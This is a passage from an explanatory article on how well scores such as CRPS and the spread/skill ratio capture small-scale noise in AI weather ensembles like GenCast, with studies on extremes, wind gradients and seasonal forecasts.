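A reliable ensemble has a spread-skill ratio of about 1, apart from a small correction for the number of members. A lower ratio means the ensemble is overconfident, and a higher ratio means it is too cautious. GenCast's ratio is typically just under 1.

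Like CRPS, the spread/skill ratio ignores how neighbouring grid points relate to each other. You could shuffle the values among the members of a good 50-member ensemble, separately at each grid point, without changing either score, because each point would keep the same 50 values. But every map would then look like static. Google DeepMind similarly points out that separate models for each location could all have an excellent CRPS while their combined forecast had no realistic weather systems.

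### How little the noise adds

A small independent error also adds very little to a large one, because errors combine through their squares. If a wind forecast is typically wrong by 3 m/s and noise adds another 0.3 m/s, the total is

√(3² + 0.3²) ≈ 3.015 m/s

The noise matches the earlier estimate of what GenCast's last denoising pass could leave behind. It is a tenth as large as the original error but raises the total error by only 0.5%.

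CRPS is even less sensitive. For a large ensemble with spread *s*, a mean that is typically wrong by *e*, and bell-shaped distributions, its expected value is

CRPS = √(2/π) × (√(*s*² + *e*²) − *s*/√2)

This is lowest when *s* equals *e*, and the curve is almost flat near that point. The table shows the effect of adding independent noise to each member of a reliable 50-member ensemble whose spread and error are both 3 m/s. The noise largely cancels in the ensemble mean, so it changes the spread much more than the error of the mean.

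| Noise in each member | Increase in a 3 m/s error | Spread/skill ratio | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.5% | 1.005 | less than 0.001% |
| 0.9 m/s | 4.4% | 1.04 | 0.05% |
| 2 m/s | 20% | 1.20 | 0.9% |

Noise of 2 m/s would be obvious in the spread/skill ratio, but it would worsen CRPS by less than 1%. Differences in CRPS between competing models are often several times larger.

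Noise can improve the scores of an overconfident ensemble because it adds spread that the ensemble lacks. Suppose GenCast's large-scale motions had 9% too little variance, as might happen if its planetary waves spread too slowly. In this example, noise of 0.9 m/s would make up the difference exactly, and the spread-skill ratio would be almost perfect. The two faults that Kim and colleagues found, too little growth at planetary scales and too much variance in the mesoscale, could therefore partly offset each other in the scores.

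As well as scoring single points, Price and colleagues averaged each variable over circular regions between 120 and 3,828 km in size and computed CRPS for the averages, which depend on how neighbouring points vary together. GenCast beat IFS-ENS on 98.1% of these targets, and on 97.6% when they used the highest value in each region instead of the average. The shuffled ensemble described above would score badly on these tests, so the results show that GenCast's larger weather patterns are spatially coherent.

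Scores pooled over regions are much weaker evidence about fine noise. If the smallest regions are 120 km across, each contains about 15 grid cells near the equator, and averaging over them reduces independent noise of 0.3 m/s to less than 0.1 m/s. Taking the maximum does not cancel noise like this, but the noise is still much smaller than the forecast error in the score. GenCast's lead over IFS-ENS also grew with the size of the region, so it was smallest where noise would matter most. That fits the GIST finding, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

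Results from other models confirm that a model can score well without being realistic at small scales. ECMWF's two versions of AIFS-CRPS had nearly the same skill despite their different spectra, and FGN outscores GenCast despite having a larger excess in geopotential. FGN's developers note that the affected wavelengths contribute too little to be visible on a map. *U-Cast* also reports consistently better CRPS than GenCast for geopotential, although its model has an excess there too. Spectra can also reveal more serious faults. Google DeepMind looked at the average spectra of forecasts from one of its trained FGN networks, discovered that the network sometimes became unstable, and replaced it.

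### Daily forecasts

Selz and Craig see "currently no indication" that the missing butterfly effect harms forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Today's starting errors also far outweigh the numerical noise from the processor. Selz and Craig did not test operational forecasts for such harm, and their remark does not cover the flat mesoscale that Kim and colleagues found.

GenCast's scores are the best evidence of how much the flat mesoscale harms its forecasts. They already reflect any noise in the forecasts, so any damage to temperature, pressure or cyclone tracks must be too small to erase GenCast's lead over IFS-ENS. A version with less noise might score better, but the AIFS-CRPS experiment suggests that the gain would be small.

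But yearly averages can hide rare failures. Selz and Craig suggest that errors spreading up from small scales may matter much more in a few situations, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America, or a tropical cyclone turning into an ordinary low as it moves towards the pole. Both can make forecasts downstream unusually poor. Whether AI ensembles do worse than physics-based ones in these cases can still only be inferred.

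### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is a natural place to look for harm, because a model trained on past weather has few or no examples of it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that IFS-HRES forecast record heat, cold and wind more accurately than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times. The AI models underestimated records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. But all three AI models give a single forecast, and the study did not test GenCast.

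Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* and found the opposite. They used operational GenCast, FGN and IFS-ENS forecasts of land temperature in 2022, up to five days ahead. A heat record counted as missed if the actual temperature was higher than in every ensemble member. IFS-ENS missed 39–45% of heat records, depending on lead time, and GenCast missed 11–21%. GenCast's advantage almost disappeared for records in Australia and the southern middle latitudes.

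Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because the three AI models forecast averages, which are bound to be milder than a record, whereas IFS-HRES produces one possible outcome. That is a good explanation for much of the disagreement, but the choice of reference data also matters. Against ERA5, the operational GenCast lost most of its advantage, and IFS-ENS gave better probabilities of records at midnight UTC. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the original result, but with a smaller gap. The two AI ensembles missed 50–52% of station records, while IFS-ENS missed 62–63%.

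These figures show no harm from GenCast's noise in forecasts of extreme heat. They cover only one year and one variable that changes smoothly from place to place, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of extreme rain or winds at jet-stream level.

### Gradients and fine structure

Users who work with differences between neighbouring points are in a different position. Forecasts of turbulence for aircraft, for example, depend on how quickly the wind changes over short distances. Take the same 3 m/s error and suppose that it belongs to a wave 2,000 km long. Add noise of 0.3 m/s that is independent at points 28 km apart, and compare the typical errors in the wind gradient:

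large-scale error: 3 × 2π / 2,000 ≈ 0.009 m/s per km

noise: 0.3 × √2 / 28 ≈ 0.015 m/s per km

together: √(0.009² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.018 m/s per km

Noise that raises the error in the wind by 0.5% nearly doubles the error in its gradient. Averaging the ensemble does not remove this noise if the user needs the strength of the gradient. Strength is always positive, so the noise in different members adds to the average instead of cancelling. An ensemble with this fault would tend to forecast strong gradients too often.

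The flaw itself is measured, in GIST maps that show grain where the jet stream should have sharp edges, but the harm to users is only inferred. Smoothing the wind before calculating gradients would remove much of the grain, but also real detail that a 0.25-degree model is supposed to provide. Researchers could test how much the noise affects users by scoring GenCast's gradients at jet level against aircraft measurements, much as Wessel and colleagues scored temperatures against weather stations. Wind near the ground is probably less affected, because GenCast's spectrum there shows no excess.

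### Seasonal forecasts

The slow rise in GenCast's small-scale energy could do more damage in runs that last for months. In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2026) ran GenCast for four months, or about 240 steps instead of the usual 30. They started 20-member forecasts on 1 November of each year from 1994 to 2024 and compared the winter averages with those from SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system.

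GenCast does not model the ocean, so the researchers had to supply sea surface temperatures. In one set of runs, they kept the 1 November departures from normal unchanged all winter, as a forecaster might. In the other, they used the temperatures that later occurred, which no forecaster could know.

| Correlation with observed winter temperature | Tropics | Northern middle and high latitudes |
|---|---|---|
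| GenCast, ocean departures kept fixed | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| GenCast, observed ocean | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| SEAS5 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

With fixed departures, GenCast's probabilities were hardly more useful than the long-term average. With the observed ocean, its temperature probabilities were about as reliable as those of SEAS5, so the main weakness was the missing ocean. GenCast also reproduced much of the rainfall pattern of a strong El Niño and a strong La Niña, and drifted no more than SEAS5.

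That is evidence that noise doesn't build up enough to ruin the large-scale weather, at least in this version. But Antonio and colleagues used the one-degree GenCast, which leaves out the finest waves, and they did not examine small-scale winds. Averaging over three months also removes most random noise. The flat mesoscale could therefore still harm seasonal forecasts, but no one has measured this. A long run of the 0.25-degree version would be a more demanding test.

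### Research on predictability

Scientists also use weather models to study the atmosphere itself, and the fixed-seed experiment shows that a scientist who had only GenCast could draw the wrong conclusion about where forecast errors come from. Selz and Craig judge physics-based models more reliable on this topic, partly because the AI models disagree so much with one another. Vonich and Hakim put more trust than Selz and Craig do in what AI models show about the limit of predictability.

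The risk may grow as AI models become a common research tool. They take little computing power to run, so scientists can do experiments that would take too much with a physics-based model, and then have nothing to check the results against. A good CRPS offers little protection, because it is calculated from forecasts with ordinary errors and doesn't measure how the model behaves when the errors are tiny.

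### How much physics a forecasting tool needs

Chen and colleagues end their study by asking, but not answering, how physically consistent an AI model must be if its only purpose is to forecast the weather.

A weather model may need only enough physics to give good forecasts, and physical consistency does not guarantee them. In the land temperatures that Wessel and colleagues examined, the spread of the physics-based IFS-ENS was only 65–70% of its error at short lead times, while GenCast was well calibrated. Weather services already correct physics-based ensembles with statistics. The method Wessel and colleagues used treats each grid cell separately, which improves local probabilities but does not preserve the physical links between places, and someone who wants only the chance of frost in one town does not need those links.

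The other answer is that scores cover only the variables and situations that someone chose to test. A user who needs a different quantity, or meets weather unlike that of the test year, has to rely on the model being right for the right reasons. Chen and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that AI models need better physical constraints to predict weather patterns and extremes reliably, and so do the GIST authors. In *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, Yoon describes the variety in today's AI ensembles as "limited by statistical properties rather than grounded in physical law". *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* calls for tests of realism alongside the usual scores, but it answers "Not at all" to the question of whether the findings make AI forecasts unreliable.

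The first answer is stronger for temperature, pressure and storm tracks, where GenCast has years of scores. The results for record heat also weaken the claim that such a model must fail in unfamiliar conditions. The second answer is stronger for gradients at jet level and for experiments with tiny errors. In those cases the known faults affect the quantity the user needs, and high scores for other quantities are no reason to trust the model on this one.
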